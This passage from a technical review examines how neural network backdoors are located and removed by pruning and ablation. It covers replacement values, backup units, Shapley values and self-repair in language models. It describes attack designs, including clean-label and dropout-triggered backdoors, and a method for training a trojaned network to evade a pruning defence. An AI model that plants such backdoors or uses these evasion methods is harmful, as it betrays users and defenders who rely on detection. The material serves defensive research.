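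Recent attack papers report pruning curves with a different shape. In 2018, attack success collapsed while clean accuracy was still high, so a defender could remove the backdoor and keep a working classifier. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* (2025) presents a backdoor that the attacker can later withdraw. When the units least active on clean inputs are pruned first, attack success and clean accuracy both stay high over a wide range of pruning and then fall sharply together. The number of units that must be removed to stop the attack is hard to interpret in this case, because the classifier fails at about the same point.

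*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) gives a cleaner test because the researchers did not fine-tune after pruning. They studied clean-label backdoors in spiking networks, whose units communicate by brief pulses. They pruned the second-to-last layer, starting with the units that fired least on clean inputs, until accuracy had dropped by four points. Attack success did not change in three of the combinations of dataset and network they tested. The two largest reductions were 25 and 28 percentage points, with standard errors of 14 and 27. The researchers attribute both to variation between training runs, but the 25-point reduction is nearly twice its standard error and could be a real effect.

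Their explanation is that a clean-label attack creates no dormant units, because the network learns the trigger with the same units it uses for clean pictures. This resembles what Veldanda and Garg found after changing the training settings, and what Li and colleagues call hybrid filters. It would explain why ranking units by clean activity fails, but it does not show that the backdoor needs many units. A small set of units that are highly active on clean pictures would produce the same flat curve, because they would all be removed last. An experimenter who has the trigger can look for such a set by ranking units in the same layer by how much the trigger changes their activity.

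## What to put in place of a removed unit

The next layer needs an input from every unit, so an experimenter who removes one must supply a value in its place. The value chosen can change a removal count by several units and can determine whether removal appears to stop the attack.

### The available replacements

Let F_k(x) be the activation of unit k on a clean picture x, and T(x) the same picture with the trigger added. L measures how far the ablated network's output is from the intact network's output.

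| Replacement | Value given to unit k | Question it answers: what would the network do if... |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | the unit were silent? |
| Clean mean | average of F_k(x′) over clean pictures x′ | the unit stayed at its usual clean level? |
| Mixed mean | (1 − p) × clean mean + p × triggered mean | the unit stayed at its average level in a set where a share p of pictures have the trigger? |
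| Resampled value | F_k(x′) for a randomly chosen picture x′ | the unit responded to an unrelated picture? |
| Paired clean value | F_k(x), while the network sees T(x) | the trigger had not affected this unit? |
| Optimal constant | the a that minimises the average of L(f(x′; k := a), f(x′)) | the unit gave no information, but did as little other harm as possible? |

Zero ablation needs no data, and every experimenter who uses it substitutes the same value. Its weakness is that some units are never at zero in normal operation.

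Replacing a unit's output with its mean on clean pictures makes the output the same for every picture but keeps the constant contribution that later layers may depend on. For a channel, the experimenter can use one mean for the whole grid or a separate mean at each position. The two give the same result if the next operation averages over the whole grid, but can differ otherwise.

Researchers can easily compute a mixed mean by accident in a backdoor experiment. A poisoned training set contains triggered pictures, and so does a test set that holds every picture both with and without the trigger. An average over either set therefore includes part of the trigger's effect.

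Resampling gives each unit a value it actually takes. If all the replacements come from one donor picture, they are also consistent with one another, but they carry evidence for that picture's label.

The most direct way to undo the trigger's effect on a unit is to replace its value with the paired clean value, which is the value it takes on the same picture without the trigger. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the general method counterfactual ablation. They note that suitable pairs are hard to construct for many language tasks and that the choice is subjective. A backdoor experiment avoids this problem because the experimenter stamped the trigger and has the original picture.

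Another objection is that the replacement still depends on the picture, so the unit keeps some information. This helps when studying the trigger, because the unit keeps its ordinary function and loses only its response to the trigger. But the intervention changes nothing on clean pictures, so we can no longer use clean accuracy to detect general damage.

### When zero is a unit's resting value

A rectified unit outputs max(0, z), where z is its weighted sum after any normalisation. If the unit fires only for the trigger, z is negative or zero on clean pictures, so the output is zero. Setting the output to zero on a triggered picture therefore restores the value it would have had without the trigger, and is the same as replacing it with the clean mean or the paired clean value.

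An experimenter can check whether a unit is silent on clean pictures by averaging its activation over a set of them. Rectified activations are never negative, so an average of exactly zero means the unit was silent on every picture in the set.

Zero is an abnormal value for a unit that is active on clean pictures. Suppose the unit's activation ranges from 4 to 6 on clean pictures and the trigger raises it to 9. The later layers learned their weights with this activation always at 4 or more. Zero ablation removes the normal activation of about 5 along with the 4 or so that the trigger added. Backdoors can use such units, as Veldanda and Garg's retrained face networks and Li, Jiang and Yi's hybrid filters showed.

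Zero can also be abnormal for a trigger-only unit if the experimenter intervenes before rectification. Suppose the unit's value there is −1 on a typical clean picture. Replacing it with 0 changes nothing if rectification comes next, because both values become 0. But a residual network adds a shortcut from an earlier layer before rectifying. If the shortcut carries 0.8, a clean picture gives max(0, 0.8 − 1) = 0, whereas zeroing the unit gives 0.8. Intervening even earlier, before batch normalisation, brings back the problem of surviving biases, which *Domino Saliency Metrics* (2022) also describes.

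### Removal counts under different replacements

In the twenty-unit network, the trigger units have a value of 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is absent. Replacing a removed unit's value with r has the same effect as a constant that remains after pruning, so the number of units that must be removed is 14/(1 − r), rounded up.

The clean mean is 0, which leaves the count at 14. If 10% of the pictures used for the mean have the trigger, r is 0.1 and the count rises to 16. If half of them do, r is 0.5 and the target label still scores 10 after all twenty units are removed. Whenever more than 30% of the pictures have the trigger, the attack still works even with all twenty units removed.

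In a variant of this example, the trigger units rest at 0.2 on clean pictures and the true label scores 10. Zero ablation lowers the target score by 1 per unit, so ten removals bring it level with the true label. Replacing each unit's activation with its clean mean lowers the score by only 0.8 per unit, so the number of removals needed is 10/0.8 = 12.5, rounded up to 13.

| Network | Replacement | Value | Removal count |
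|---|---|---|---|
| Resting level 0, true label 6 | zero or clean mean | 0 | 14 |
| Resting level 0, true label 6 | mean, 10% triggered | 0.1 | 16 |
| Resting level 0, true label 6 | mean, 50% triggered | 0.5 | none |
| Resting level 0.2, true label 10 | zero | 0 | 10 |
| Resting level 0.2, true label 10 | clean mean | 0.2 | 13 |
| Resting level 0.2, true label 10 | mean, 10% triggered | 0.28 | 14 |

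Both 10 and 13 are correct counts for the variant. The attack fails only once ten units are silenced or thirteen stop responding to the trigger. Ten zero ablations take 10 points from the target label, but the trigger supplied only 8 of those points. Replacing a unit's activation with its clean mean removes only what the trigger added, so it is the better choice for a claim about the trigger.

Resampling from a mixed set is riskier than averaging over it. Suppose 10% of the donor pictures have the trigger, and the experimenter takes all the replacement values for a test picture from one donor. One time in ten, the donor has the trigger and every "removed" unit returns to 1. The attack success rate in the original network then never falls below 10%, however many trigger units are removed, so the network has no removal count at a 5% threshold. If each unit has its own donor instead, the rate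 is 8.3% after seventeen removals and 2.8% after eighteen, so the count is 18. Using only clean donors avoids both problems and gives a count of 14.

The replacement matters in isolation tests too, where the experimenter ablates everything except a few trigger units. In the hundred-unit layer from the discussion of rankings, two units support each of ten classes with 3 points apiece. Zero ablation removes all the evidence for ordinary labels, so one trigger unit is enough to produce the target label. Averages over a balanced set of clean pictures give every class, including the target, 0.6 points, and one trigger unit is enough to break the tie. But values from a single clean donor give the donor's label its full 6 points, so the target needs seven trigger units unless the donor belongs to the target class.

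### The constant that does least harm

Li and Janson set out to measure how well a network could have performed without a given component. They distinguish two ways a replacement can harm performance. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing is the insertion of false information, which can make the network mistake the input for a different one or process it in a way it never processed a training input. Only deletion reflects the component's importance, so they look for the replacement constant that adds the least harm beyond deletion.

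They prove that replacing the component with the optimal constant gives an average loss no higher than replacing it with zero, the mean or a resampled value. Each of these methods uses a value that does not depend on the current input, either a constant or a random draw from a set of constants, and the average loss over random draws cannot be lower than the loss for the best constant. The optimal constant gives the network no more information than the other methods do, so any extra loss under those methods must come from spoofing.

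No general formula gives the optimal constant. Li and Janson start from the mean and adjust the value by gradient descent. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate computations inside language models, uses the same approach. It allows up to 1,000 steps, checks the loss on separate data every 50 steps, and stops early if it has not improved for 150.

Li and Janson tested the method on the language model GPT-2-small, using sentences in which two people go to a shop and one gives something to the other. The model has to supply the recipient's name. They ablated the model's components one at a time and measured how much the loss rose.

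| Replacement | Loss increase under optimal ablation, as a share of the increase under this method (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled value | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

The shares cannot exceed 100%, because optimal ablation minimises the loss, but their size is still informative. For the median component, about nine-tenths of the harm from zero ablation came from using zero as the replacement value. The correlations are better evidence that optimal ablation measures something real, since its definition does not guarantee agreement with counterfactual ablation.

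For a backdoor, the result of optimal ablation depends heavily on which pictures are used to compute the constant. On triggered pictures, the intact network gives the target label, so the loss is lowest when the ablated network gives it too. Each unit in the twenty-unit network is always at 1 on these pictures, so replacing it with the constant 1 changes nothing, and optimal ablation would rate all twenty units as unimportant. This is correct in the narrow sense that a unit that never varies carries no information within that set, but it is useless as a removal test. Computing the constant on clean pictures and applying it to triggered ones gives a constant of 0 and a removal count of 14.

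Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may activate mechanisms that the network was not using. They consider this unlikely for a sufficiently complex task, since keeping spare mechanisms would waste the network's capacity. This argument is weaker for a backdoor, because its rule is simple enough for a network to implement several times.

### Zero and the mean in image classifiers

None of the experiments in this subsection and the next compared zero with the mean as replacements for backdoor units in an image classifier. They tested the two replacements in other networks, so their results apply to backdoors only by analogy.

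Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) made the most relevant comparison in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 without a backdoor and ablated a growing number of channels, setting them either to zero or to their mean over the training set, calculated separately for each position in the grid. Setting channels to zero did significantly less damage, so they used it in all their other experiments.

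This seems to contradict the reasoning behind mean-replacement pruning, a way of shrinking networks. *Detecting Dead Weights and Units in Neural Networks* (2018) proposes replacing a unit with its mean over a validation set, on the expectation that this will change the loss less than replacing it with zero. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that the mean is the best constant under certain conditions. One of these is that a small change in the unit's activation on any one training example leaves the loss unchanged to a first approximation, which is roughly true of a well-trained network.

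Replacing a unit's activation with its mean can give a smaller average error than replacing it with zero, yet do more harm to the network. Suppose the activation is 10 on one picture in ten and 0 on the rest, so its mean is 1. Replacing it with zero gives an average squared error of 0.1 × 10² = 10, and replacing it with the mean gives 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 9² = 9. But zero matches the unit's actual activation on 90% of pictures, while the mean never does. If losing an occasional strong signal disrupts the network less than a constant weak one does, zero will do less harm.

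Morcos and colleagues similarly warn that setting a unit to a highly unlikely value would probably damage performance badly. Many rectified units output zero on most images, which may explain the result, although their experiment does not test this. The 2018 pruning paper raises a related concern about using the mean for tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. If such a unit's output is usually near one extreme or the other, its mean can fall in the middle, where the output rarely is.

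Trigger units switch between two states, so the proof in *Causal Mechanism Reduction* offers little support in their case. Replacing an activation of 1 with 0.1 is a large change, and it changes the label only if the target class no longer has the highest score.

Mean replacement has a practical advantage when the next operation is linear. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) deletes the neurons whose activations vary least and moves their means into the next layer's bias. If W is the next layer's weight matrix, b its bias, h the activations with the removed units at zero, and μ the removed units' means, then

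W(h + μ) + b = Wh + (b + Wμ)

Deleting units and adding their mean contribution to the next layer's bias produces exactly the same output as mean ablation. Someone examining a pruned network should check that bias before describing the removal as zero ablation.

Other pruning results show that replacing a unit's output with its mean can still do serious damage. Li and Janson cite *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) as an example of mean ablation. Ghorbani and Zou scored filters by their contribution to performance, allowing for interactions between them. Removing the 30 highest-scoring filters effectively destroyed the accuracy of Inception-v3, a large image classifier.

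*Dissecting Language Models* (2024) is closer in purpose to backdoor removal, because it prunes neurons to make a language model lose a chosen skill. It reports that adjusting the bias to account for the neurons' mean activations did not work well in early testing, but it mentions this only briefly and for one type of neuron.

### Zero and the mean in language models

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) suggests that the choice between zero and mean ablation matters when units' mean activations are not close to zero. For each of a range of grammatical phenomena, the researchers ablated the 1% of a model's units most closely associated with it, first with zero and then with the mean, and compared the falls in performance. In five of the seven model families, the correlation between the two sets of results was between 0.988 and 0.999. Mean activations in these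 models were very close to zero, about 0.0001 or less, so the two ablations were almost the same intervention. The correlation was 0.766 for Gemma and 0.541 for GPT-2, whose mean activations often differ significantly from zero.

The largest comparison is in Li and Subramani's *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). They studied circuits, small sets of components that researchers consider responsible for a behaviour, in five language models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. They built circuits from two kinds of component. The larger kind were attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and whole multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks, which process each position separately. The smaller kind were single neurons inside those blocks.

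Their procedure had four steps:

1. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, estimate how much each part contributes to the answer and keep the top 10%. They used two estimation methods, EAP-IG and RelP, which can select quite different circuits.
2. Form the task's circuit from the parts selected in at least half of the examples.
3. Ablate the circuit and measure accuracy on 200 new examples.
4. Ablate a random set of the same size and composition from outside the circuit, and compare.

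Their necessity score is

necessity = (accuracy with the random set ablated − accuracy with the circuit ablated) / accuracy of the intact model

A score of 0 means that removing the circuit does no more harm than removing random parts. The score was calculated first with zero ablation and then with mean ablation, which used the mean activation over altered prompts with a different correct answer. The equivalent for a backdoor would be the mean over clean pictures.

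| Circuit | Zero ablation | Mean ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Larger components, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Larger components, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 |

These averages over all models and tasks differ little, and Li and Subramani conclude that their findings hold under either ablation. Scores for individual models differ more. For the RelP neuron circuits, the score fell from 0.48 to 0.39 in Llama-3.2-3B and from 0.49 to 0.36 in its Instruct version. In Qwen3-4B, the score for neurons was 0.51 under both ablations, but the score for larger components rose from 0.08 to 0.15.

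The two ablations agree on average, but the result for a single trojaned network could still shift as much as the Llama models' did. The necessity score can also hide a change in overall damage. It subtracts the effect of the random set, so it would stay the same if mean ablation did less harm to both sets by the same amount. A removal count would change, because it depends on the attack success rate itself. Even if two ablations correlate almost perfectly, their counts could differ, because one may be consistently weaker than the other.

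### A backdoor that zero ablation sets off

For some units, zero is the signal for the target label. Salem, Backes and Zhang (2020), in *Don't Trigger Me! A Triggerless Backdoor Attack Against Deep Neural Networks*, built such a backdoor using dropout, a training technique that sets randomly chosen units to zero. The attacker selects one or more neurons and trains the network normally on most batches of pictures, with dropout and correct labels. On the rest, chosen at random, the attacker sets exactly the selected neurons to zero and trains the network to give the target label.

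The attacker then leaves dropout switched on at a low rate after training. The network usually behaves normally, but whenever the selected neurons happen to drop out together, it gives the target label to whatever picture it is processing, and the picture needs no trigger.

Salem and colleagues tested this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, with one selected neuron in the second-to-last layer and a dropout rate of 0.1%. They submitted each picture 5,000 times and counted the attack as successful if the network gave the target label at least once. The attack success rate used elsewhere allows one attempt per picture. Success was almost 100% on all three datasets. Accuracy was about 0.2 percentage points below that of a clean network on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 1.1 points below on CelebA.

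Their results let us estimate how reliably setting the selected neurons to zero produces the target label. With N selected neurons in one layer and a dropout rate R, the chance that all of them drop out in one query is R^N. For one neuron and a rate of 0.001, the chance that it drops out at least once in q queries is 1 − 0.999^q.

| Queries per picture | Chance of at least one drop | Expected success if a tenth of the pictures are from the target class | Reported success on CIFAR-10 |
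|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39% | 45% | about 46% |
| 1,500 | 78% | 80% | about 80% |
| 2,500 | 92% | 93% | about 92% |

The third column is based on the assumptions that every drop produces the target label and that pictures from the target class always count as successes. Salem and colleagues describe using the whole test dataset, which would include those pictures. The close match suggests that setting this one neuron to zero forces the target label almost every time.

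The formula does not explain the result for fifty selected neurons on CelebA. At a dropout rate of 10%, the chance of dropping all fifty in one query is 10⁻⁵⁰, yet the attack succeeded on about 15% of pictures within 5,000 queries. Those successes must have another cause, such as pictures from the target class, ordinary errors, or a response to dropping only some of the neurons.

The choice of replacement determines here whether ablation reveals the backdoor. Suppose the selected neuron is normally at 1, and the target label's score is 20 − 20 × activation. On a clean picture, the target label scores 0 and the true label scores 6, so the network gives the true label. Zero ablation raises the target's score to 20, and the network gives the target label instead. Mean ablation leaves the neuron at 1 and changes nothing, so an experimenter who used only mean ablation would find no sign of the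 backdoor.

Ordinary dropout usually makes zero ablation a more accurate measure of deletion because, as Li and Janson note, it teaches a network to treat zero as a sign that a unit carries no information. They add that it encourages redundancy, because the network has to work when random units are missing. But Salem and colleagues used dropout to give zero a specific meaning for one neuron while leaving it nearly neutral for the others. Training with dropout therefore doesn't guarantee that zero is a safe replacement for a particular unit.

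A backdoor with an ordinary trigger can cause the same problem if the trigger works by silencing a normally active unit. Zero ablation then has the same effect as the trigger, while substituting the paired clean value reverses that effect. An experimenter can detect this by counting how many clean pictures from other classes receive the target label after each ablation. Errors that nearly all go to the target label suggest that the ablation has activated the backdoor, whereas a fall in clean accuracy alone would look like ordinary damage.

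## Finding out whether other units compensate

If ablating a unit does not stop an attack, the unit may play no part in it, or other units may be compensating for its loss, as in the twenty-unit network.

Three mechanisms can hide a unit's contribution in this way:

- **Parallel units.** Several units are active at once and supply more than the target label needs. The rest carry on exactly as before when one goes. Wang and colleagues appeal to redundancy of this sort to explain one of their own pruning results.
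- **Silent backups.** A unit is inactive in the intact network and becomes active when another unit is removed.
- **Lost competing evidence.** The ablation also removes activity that supported the true label, so the remaining trigger units have less to outweigh.

Strictly speaking, only a silent backup compensates, because only it changes its activity to make up for the loss.

### A backup that activity rankings miss

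Let s be a signal from the early layers that is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Unit A copies this signal. Unit B is in a later layer. It receives s through a shortcut around A's layer, and it also receives A's output with a weight of −2:

A = s

B = max(0, s − 2A)

Each unit adds ten times its activation to the target label's score, and the true label scores 6. On a triggered picture:

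| Ablated | A | B | Target score | Label given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 10 | target |
| A | 0 | 1 | 10 | target |
| B | 1 | 0 | 10 | target |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | true |

Removing either unit alone has no effect on the attack, but removing both stops it. B's activation is zero on every picture, with or without the trigger, so ranking units by their activity on triggered pictures, or by how much the trigger changes their activity, puts B level with units that do nothing. Pruning the least active units first would remove B, but it would also remove every idle unit in the network.

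Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that this blind spot is general. Suppose a third unit, C, has the same outgoing weight as B but never fires, even when A is ablated. In the intact network, B and C have the same activation, the same effect when ablated alone, and the same derivative (the rate at which the output would change with the unit's activation). B and C differ only after A is ablated, so no score calculated from these measurements can distinguish them.

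B can compensate without retraining. Ablating A changes one of the numbers B receives, and B applies the same formula with the same weights. B's output changes while the network processes a single picture, and the change disappears when the experimenter restores A.

Units in the same layer of a feedforward classifier do not receive one another's output, so a backup that switches on when A is ablated must be in a later layer. Ablating all of A's layer and nothing else would not stop this attack, because s still reaches B through the shortcut.

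Weakening A can disrupt the attack more than removing it. At half its normal level, A adds only 5 to the target score but still keeps B inactive, so the true label wins with a score of 6. The attack fails whenever A is held between 0.4 and 0.6. Replacing A's activation with its mean over a set in which half the pictures have the trigger would therefore make A look necessary, while zero ablation would make it look unnecessary.

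### Recording, removing groups and measuring interactions

Recording the later layers shows whether any unit has responded to an ablation:

1. Run a triggered picture through the intact network and record the activation of every later unit.
2. Ablate A, run the picture again, and list the units whose activations have changed.
3. Ablate A once more while holding those units at the values recorded in step 1.

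In the example, step 3 holds B at 0 and the attack fails, which shows that B was compensating. The amount of compensation is the change in the target score when later units are free to respond, minus the change when they are held. For A this is 0 − (−10) = 10. For one of the twenty parallel trigger units it is −1 − (−1) = 0. Removing that unit lowers the score by its full contribution, and the label does not change only because the target had a lead of 14.

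Removing units in pairs shows whether their effects add up. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, a study of simulated fly nervous systems, define the interaction between units i and j as

γ = D(M ∪ {i, j}) + D(M) − D(M ∪ {i}) − D(M ∪ {j})

where D is the damage done by removing a set of units and M is whatever has already been removed. A positive value means that removing both does more damage than the two separate removals added together. If D is the fall in attack success, γ is 0 + 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 for A and B. For the AND pair, in which removing either unit stops the attack, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1.

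Testing every pair of units can still miss redundancy. In the intact twenty-unit network, γ is zero for every pair because removing two trigger units does not stop the backdoor behavior. It becomes 1 only after twelve others have been removed. This is why M matters and why experimenters also have to remove larger groups.

It also helps to calculate γ from the target label's lead over the true label instead of from the attack success rate. Each parallel trigger unit takes 1 off the lead however many others have gone, so its interactions on this scale are zero. A and B still interact strongly, since removing either costs nothing and removing both costs 10. The three mechanisms then look like this in the examples:

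| Mechanism | Recording after the ablation | Interaction in the target's lead | What stops the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel units | other trigger units unchanged | 0 | removing enough of them |
| Silent backup | B rises from 0 to 1 | +10 | removing A and holding B at 0 |
| Lost competing evidence | the true label's score falls | 0 | restoring the units that support the true label |

In real networks, two parallel units that feed a later unit with a ceiling on its output would also interact positively, so researchers still need the recording.

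Reversing the order of removal is an easy check on any removal curve. If we remove the twenty trigger units in order from 1 to 20, the attack fails at unit 14. In the reverse order, it fails at unit 7. Both orders take fourteen removals, but a different unit appears decisive in each. Removing a unit that is necessary by itself would stop the attack immediately in either order. The number of removals needed also depends on competing evidence. If we first remove the units supporting the true label, the attack fails only after we remove all twenty trigger units.

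Restoring units from a fully ablated set complements removing them, as the AND and OR pairs showed. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves in general that methods that disrupt connections cannot recover every member of an OR arrangement, and that methods that restore connections cannot recover every member of an AND arrangement.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. A layer of 512 channels has 130,816 pairs and about 22 million triples. Random sampling is a poor substitute where interactions are rare. In a simulated fly walking circuit, Mahdavi and colleagues found one pair with an interaction of −0.89, but 24 randomly chosen pairs all gave exactly zero.

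An alternative that needs fewer ablations is to remove a large group of units and split it only if the behaviour fails. Parts that are harmless to remove separately must then be removed together as a check. This check failed 72.7% of the time in small invented systems containing a redundant pair and never in additive systems, so a failed check is a sign of redundancy.

Gong and colleagues' conditional co-ablation is useful when the experimenter already suspects some units. The experimenter measures the effect of ablating each remaining unit, first with the suspects intact and then with them ablated, and ranks the units by how much the effect grows. With A as the suspect, B's effect on the target score grows from 0 to 10, and C's stays at 0. Testing n candidates takes about 2n ablations, far fewer than testing all their combinations.

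### Shapley values

Cumulative removal gives all the credit to whichever unit is removed at the moment the attack fails. The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, averages over every possible order instead. Let N be the n units under study, and let m(C) be the attack success rate when only the units in C remain out of N. The Shapley value of unit i is

φᵢ = sum over all C ⊆ N∖{i} of [c!(n − c − 1)!/n!] × [m(C ∪ {i}) − m(C)]

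where c is the number of units in C. The second bracket is the difference unit i makes when it joins C. The first is the share of all orders in which exactly the units of C come before it.

The twenty-unit network outputs the target label when at least seven trigger units remain, so a unit changes the label only when it joins exactly six others. There are 27,132 ways to choose those six from the other nineteen, and the Shapley formula gives each a weight of 6! × 13!/20! = 1/542,640. Every unit therefore has a Shapley value of 27,132/542,640 = 1/20, although removing any one alone does not change the label. Adding the units one at a time in random order gives the same value, because the seventh unit changes the label and every unit is equally likely to be seventh.

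The values always add up to the attack success rate of the intact network minus the rate with all of N removed, which is 1 here. Units that oppose the attack get negative values. If N also includes two units that each give the true label 3 points, those two get about −0.16 each, and the value of each trigger unit rises to about 0.066.

A and B each get a Shapley value of 1/2, so the method identifies the silent unit. But the two units in the AND pair also get 1/2 each. The Shapley value measures how much a unit contributes across all combinations, so it doesn't distinguish redundant units from units that work only together. The interaction term does distinguish them. Getting a removal count still requires a removal curve.

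### Evidence from trojaned image classifiers

*Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation* (Guan, Tu and colleagues, 2021) uses Shapley values to choose which neurons to prune. The defender has one clean image per class and no knowledge of the trigger, so the method first reconstructs a trigger from the network. It then removes neurons in 50 random orders, records how far each removal lowers the attack success rate, and averages the results.

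They used two shortcuts. Once attack success fell below a threshold such as 20%, they discarded the rest of that order. After 30 orders, they also favoured placing neurons with high estimates early in the order. Of their top 50 neurons, 46 were in the top 70 of a reference estimate from 5,000 orders, compared with 27 for a rival sampling method.

Discarding the end of each order changes the values. In the twenty-unit network, each trigger unit would average 1/14 instead of 1/20, because the average would leave out the six positions after the attack has failed. The ranking would not change. However, 50 random orders is a small sample for a network like this. A given unit has a 7.7% chance of never being the fourteenth removed, so one or two of the twenty would probably score zero.

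After pruning, the defence fine-tunes the network. The comparison below is with Fine-Pruning given the same few images.

| Attack | Success before | Success after Shapley pruning | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after Shapley pruning | Success and clean accuracy after Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 99.57% | 0.06% | 86.05% | 85.63% | 10.19%, 35.39% |
| BadNets, traffic signs | 99.60% | 0.49% | 97.03% | 96.94% | 6.16%, 96.26% |
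| WaNet (a warping of the image), traffic signs | 98.10% | 0.93% | 98.21% | 97.54% | 10.82%, 37.90% |

Fine-tuning makes these results unsuitable as removal tests. But Guan and colleagues also plotted both rates during pruning, and they report that removing about 1% of all neurons eliminated the backdoor, compared with about 25% for Fine-Pruning. These backdoors were evidently not spread so widely that most of the network could compensate for the loss of a few neurons.

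Guan and colleagues credit the method's success to its allowance for interactions between neurons. But it also has the advantage of measuring attack success directly, while Fine-Pruning uses only activity on clean images. Comparing the method with a ranking based on attack success after removing each neuron alone would show how much averaging over removal orders adds.

Lost competing evidence probably explains a result that Tan and Shokri (2019) obtained with a traffic-sign classifier in *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*. The defence they wanted to evade prunes neurons, starting with those whose average activation differs most between clean and triggered pictures. On an ordinary trojaned network, it reduced attack success to 0% and lowered accuracy by about 8%.

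Tan and Shokri then trained the network to shrink the activations of its backdoor neurons to a hundred-thousandth of their former size while preserving its behaviour. The pruning defence now removed clean neurons first. Accuracy fell sharply and attack success rose. They explain that removing the clean neurons increased the relative strength of the backdoor signal.

The twenty-unit network behaved in the same way when ablating the units that supported the true label made a failed attack succeed again.

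General damage could also explain both Tan and Shokri's result and the late rise in attack success that Zheng and colleagues saw. One could test this by counting the clean pictures from other classes that the network gives the target label. If there are few, the trigger is still causing the attack to succeed.

### Neurons that matter only in groups

The remaining evidence comes from nervous systems and language models, and it applies to trojaned image classifiers only by analogy. Geneticists call the pattern synthetic lethality, in which an organism survives the deletion of either of two genes but dies if both are deleted.

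Towlson and Barabási (2019), in *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system*, looked for the equivalent in the wiring diagram of a roundworm. They simulated removing every pair and triple of its 279 neurons and calculated how many muscles the touch-sensing neurons could still control independently. Of the 38,781 pairs, 57 reduced control when removed even though removing either neuron alone did not (they report 58 because they count the trivial case of removing both input neurons). Of about 3.6 million triples, only 46 reduced control without containing a single neuron or pair whose removal already did.

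Twenty of those triples come from one group of six neurons, which provide the only connections to four muscles. Controlling four muscles independently takes four separate signals, so the group can lose any two neurons without effect, but losing a third removes control of one muscle. These are parallel units with a removal count of three. The calculation uses only the wiring, not neural activity, so it could not have detected a silent backup.

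Experiments on living worms have shown the same pattern. Towlson and Barabási cite work in which worms could still move backwards after researchers destroyed either of two classes of neuron, AVA or AVD, but not after they destroyed both.

### Self-repair in language models

The best evidence that later units respond to an ablation comes from language models, where researchers call the effect self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated the attention layers of a 7-billion-parameter model one at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. Before and after each ablation, they measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the score of the model's original answer.

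In McGrath and colleagues' examples, one later attention layer increased its contribution while the others hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. The model was trained without dropout, which earlier researchers had suspected as the cause of such compensation. A classifier trained without dropout could therefore also compensate.

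Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads on ordinary text. The compensation was incomplete and varied greatly from one word to the next, sometimes exceeding the loss. They identified two causes that involve no backup.

One is normalisation, in which these models divide their running total of activity by its overall size before producing scores. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division magnifies what remains. By a rough measure, the magnification made up for about 30% of a head's direct effect. An image classifier with batch normalisation should not show the same effect, because it divides by standard deviations fixed during training. It could if the experimenter left it in training mode, in which it recalculates them for each batch.

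The other cause is a counterweight, a later unit that partly cancels an earlier one. In Rushing and Nanda's example, one component adds x to a score and a later one subtracts 0.7x in response. Removing the first also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3x. In a backdoor, a counterweight would make a trigger unit look less important than it is. It could not keep the attack working by itself, because it never adds to the target score.

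Gong and colleagues provide stronger evidence of true backups. They studied GPT-2-small on the same recipient-naming task as Li and Janson. Removing the three heads that normally supply the name reduced the right answer's lead, initially 2.57, by only 0.28. Removing them together with eight known backup heads reduced the lead by 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects.

Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941 at picking out those eight from 141 candidates, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When Gong and colleagues started from other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score dropped to about 0.40, so the backups were specific to the three main heads. They also ran the same test as holding B at 0, removing the three main heads while holding the selected backups at their original outputs,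 and the lead fell sharply.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether backups switch on at all. Instead of simply deleting an upstream signal, they varied its strength λ between its normal level, 1, and its reverse, −1. A unit that switches on should stay flat and then rise, as B does when A falls below half its normal level. They found straight lines instead:

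contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is a constant, and γ is now the slope of the line. Of the 81 later components they tested in four models, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the upstream signal. The lines predicted responses at untested strengths with a median error of 9% of each component's range. On the GPT-2-small task, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern, and all seven were counterweights.

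The two findings are compatible. A head with a constant contribution of 5 and a slope of −5 contributes 0 when the upstream signal is at its normal level of 1, and 5 when the signal is gone. It looks dormant in the intact model and important once the signal is removed, even though its response has no threshold. With or without a threshold, an experimenter has to remove both the upstream component and the head to stop the behaviour. But a fixed slope does not support the claim that the network detects a loss and responds to it.

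Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that even without ablation, adjacent layers partly reverse each other's output in five of seven model families. GPT-2 was one of the two exceptions, so this effect cannot explain its backup heads.

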